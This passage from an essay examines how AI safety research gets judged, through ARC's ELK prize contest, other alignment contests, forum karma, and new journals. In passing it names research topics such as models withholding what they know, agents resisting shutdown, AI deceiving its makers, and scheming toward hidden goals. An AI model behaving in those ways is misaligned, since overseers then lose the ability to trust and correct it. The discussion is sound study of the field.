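Contests avoid some of these difficulties because the organisers choose the question and understand why it matters. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit Christiano founded, offered prizes for ways to get an AI system to report what it knows. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that this is difficult because people can train a system only on questions whose answers they think they know. A system that tells the truth may give the same answers during training as one that says what people would believe, so nothing favours the truthful one.

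ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the problem as unsolved in the worst case. For every training method ARC had thought of, it could describe a situation in which the model would give clearly bad answers even though it had the information to answer correctly. ARC accepted that these situations might never arise in practice.

Counterexamples make an argument easier to judge. If a judge describes a situation in which a method fails, the method's author can check each step and then repair the method or abandon it. This is more like finding an error in a proof than finding an essay unpersuasive. However, a method that survives has been shown to handle only the counterexamples people have thought of so far. The test also favours methods that work in every imaginable case over ones that would usually work.

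ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. About 16% of the proposals won a main prize, worth $7,800 on average. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first 30 proposals came from 25 people and earned $70,000.

Some strong entrants already had close ties to the field. ARC would have awarded Holden Karnofsky $15,000, but he was ineligible because he was on its board. He had also helped make Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision on MIRI. Jacob Hilton, who won one first-round prize alone and shared another, was then at OpenAI. He now runs ARC, which suggests that the judges recognised able people, but he was already an insider when he won.

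Dividing credit for an idea can be as hard as judging the idea. In a comment on the forum version of *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, one prizewinner estimated that he would have been half as likely to have his idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He divided the credit using the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds across every order in which the contributors could join. If the idea is worth 1, the prizewinner alone is worth 0.5, Viteri's comment alone is worth 0, and together they are worth 1.

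Viteri's share = (0 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 25%

Prizewinner's share = (0.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 75%

He suggested that ARC give Viteri a quarter of the prize, and believed it had. A citation would have credited the comment without indicating how important it was.

ARC later published a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, which roughly means treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC called this open problem central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge, so it was still working on latent knowledge after the contest, and its main direction came from its own research programme. It is unclear whether any of the 32 winning proposals contributed to that direction.

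### Two other contests

The AI Alignment Awards, launched in late 2022, offered prizes for work on two problems: how to stop a system from learning a goal that fits its training but differs from what its makers intended, and how to build a useful agent that does not resist being switched off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley won a prize for work on the second, known as the shutdown problem. His idea led to further research, though mainly his own. He later published on the problem in a philosophy journal and, with colleagues, trained simple agents to test his proposal.

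Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest offered $225,000 for essays on the probability that AI as capable as people would arrive by 2043, and the probability that, if it arrived by 2070, humanity would lose control of it with catastrophic results. The judges, who worked for the funder, looked for essays that informed their own thinking. Gross and Bergstrom value a study in much the same way, but the contest's measure depended on what its judges already knew, so an essay could win by teaching them something that was familiar to other experts.

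The contest rewarded disagreement. One winning essay argued that AI systems would be less than 1% likely to deceive their makers by default, which contradicted a major worry in the field. When it announced the results, Open Philanthropy warned readers not to take the winners as a guide to its "settled institutional tastes" in research. A commenter asked how the funder had changed its views because of the contest. An answer giving its probabilities before and after would have measured how much the essays influenced it.

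### Credit on the forums

On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, readers assign credit continuously by voting. Votes earn an author points, called karma, and users with more karma can cast stronger votes. If ten newcomers each add 1 point to a post and three established users each subtract 6, the post ends up with −8 points, although most voters liked it. Weighted voting protects the forum from crowds who know little about the subject, but it gives the most influence to people whose earlier views were popular there.

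Admission to the Alignment Forum depends on similar judgements. Transformer reports that authors need "significant trust" from existing members, and that working on alignment professionally is not enough. One suggested way to earn it is to post a lot of very good alignment material on LessWrong. University jobs require conference papers, but a professor who has many of them may therefore still need to build a second reputation to join the forum.

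Forum comments can correct mistakes quickly. adamShimi wrote that hardly anyone still hoped to solve alignment by turning all of philosophy into mathematics. Bensinger objected that MIRI had never aimed to do this, and adamShimi admitted to exaggerating. Few journal reviewers would have known MIRI's intentions so well. But Bensinger was defending his own employer, and only three people, including the author, wrote the ten comments. A journal editor would normally look for at least one reviewer without a stake in the question.

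LessWrong's yearly review addresses a different problem: readers first vote on a post before anybody knows whether its ideas will last. In the review, users nominate posts that are at least a year old, review them and then vote. The delay lets voters consider whether they have used an idea or seen it fail. Wang and colleagues' findings on the slow recognition of novel papers support such a delay. However, most voters belong to the community that read the post originally, so a mistake they all share could survive both votes.

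*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, argues that AI safety has become a community whose social life and research reinforce each other. It examines web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, which together can let the same people recruit newcomers, define the important problems and reward the answers. Transformer makes a related criticism, quoting a paper on scheming, the pursuit of hidden goals by AI systems. That paper warns of groupthink among a small set of overlapping authors and compares their work to the overconfident research on ape language of the 1970s. Those scheming studies were largely experiments, so experimental work can be insular too.

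Insiders can also miss work done elsewhere. Researchers in language processing told *Transformer* that newcomers to interpretability often reinvent existing methods. The outside reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* likewise complained that MIRI had built its own framework when a suitable one already existed. Forum members who had all read the same posts might not have noticed the existing framework.

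Defenders reply that specialists understand the question and general reviewers often do not. The 2016 review gives this some support. Christiano, the adviser most optimistic about MIRI's work, had thought about the relevant topics for longer than the others, and Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem more deeply. He had also collaborated with MIRI, so sympathy is another possible explanation. In Boudreau and colleagues' medical experiment, by contrast, the evaluators closest to a proposal's subject were harsher than the others.

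### Journals and paid reviews

Safety researchers have disagreed for years about whether they need their own formal venue. When adamShimi proposed an alignment journal or conference, Ryan Carey replied that existing venues were improving on their own. Conferences had added keywords for AI safety, about ten papers had appeared in a year, and their authors would go on to review later safety papers. This could help experimental work grow quickly, but it would do less for conceptual work, because conceptual papers are rarely accepted and so few of their authors would become reviewers.

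The new Alignment Journal gives reviewers of conceptual safety work a shared venue, and its rule against benchmark papers keeps measured results from crowding out arguments. But because it is a specialist journal, it may recruit the same people who vote on the forums. Its reviews would be more independent if editors paired an alignment researcher with someone from logic, philosophy or machine learning, as Open Philanthropy did in 2016. The journal is too new for its decisions to be checked against later citations.

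The Unjournal separates evaluation from publication. It pays experts to assess research that is already public, then posts their reports and ratings, and authors can reply. Evaluators give a range to show their uncertainty and can predict what level of journal will accept the paper. An author could show a hiring committee a detailed public assessment without waiting for a journal. However, the Unjournal concentrates on economics and other quantitative social science, so its evaluations have so far dealt little with arguments about misaligned AI.

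### Agreement, cost and later influence

Among these cases, the 2016 review offers the best evidence of how much reviewers agree, because several people independently judged the same papers and the funder published many of their reasons. They agreed more about which papers were unimpressive than about why. Forum scores do not show how much voters disagreed, since a score of 20 may come from 20 favourable votes or from 60 favourable and 40 unfavourable ones. ARC announced its decisions as an organisation, so it is also unclear from the announcements how often its judges disagreed.

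Careful judgement took a lot of time. Dewey alone spent 100 hours, or 20 hours for each of MIRI's five results, not counting the time of the reviewers, the advisers or MIRI's staff. At 20 hours each, one person would need about 240 working years to judge the 21,575 valid submissions to NeurIPS in 2025. ARC's prizes came to about $1,400 per proposal, but that money paid for ideas, and judging them took additional staff time. Forum votes take very little time, so users can judge thousands of posts.

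There is no good record of how well any of these systems predicts later influence, mostly because nobody has tracked it. Logical induction is the most informative case. One adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* thought that reconciling its approach with MIRI's other one might produce a more exciting result, but was not very optimistic. Logical induction, the result that changed the funder's mind, came from that combination, though one success of this kind could easily be luck.

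ARC's contest would allow a better test, because 141 of its 197 proposals won neither a prize nor an honourable mention. Researchers who had not been told which proposals won could trace which ones later work used. If later work used the unrewarded proposals about as often as the winners, the judges had little ability to pick useful ideas, even on a problem they had defined themselves.
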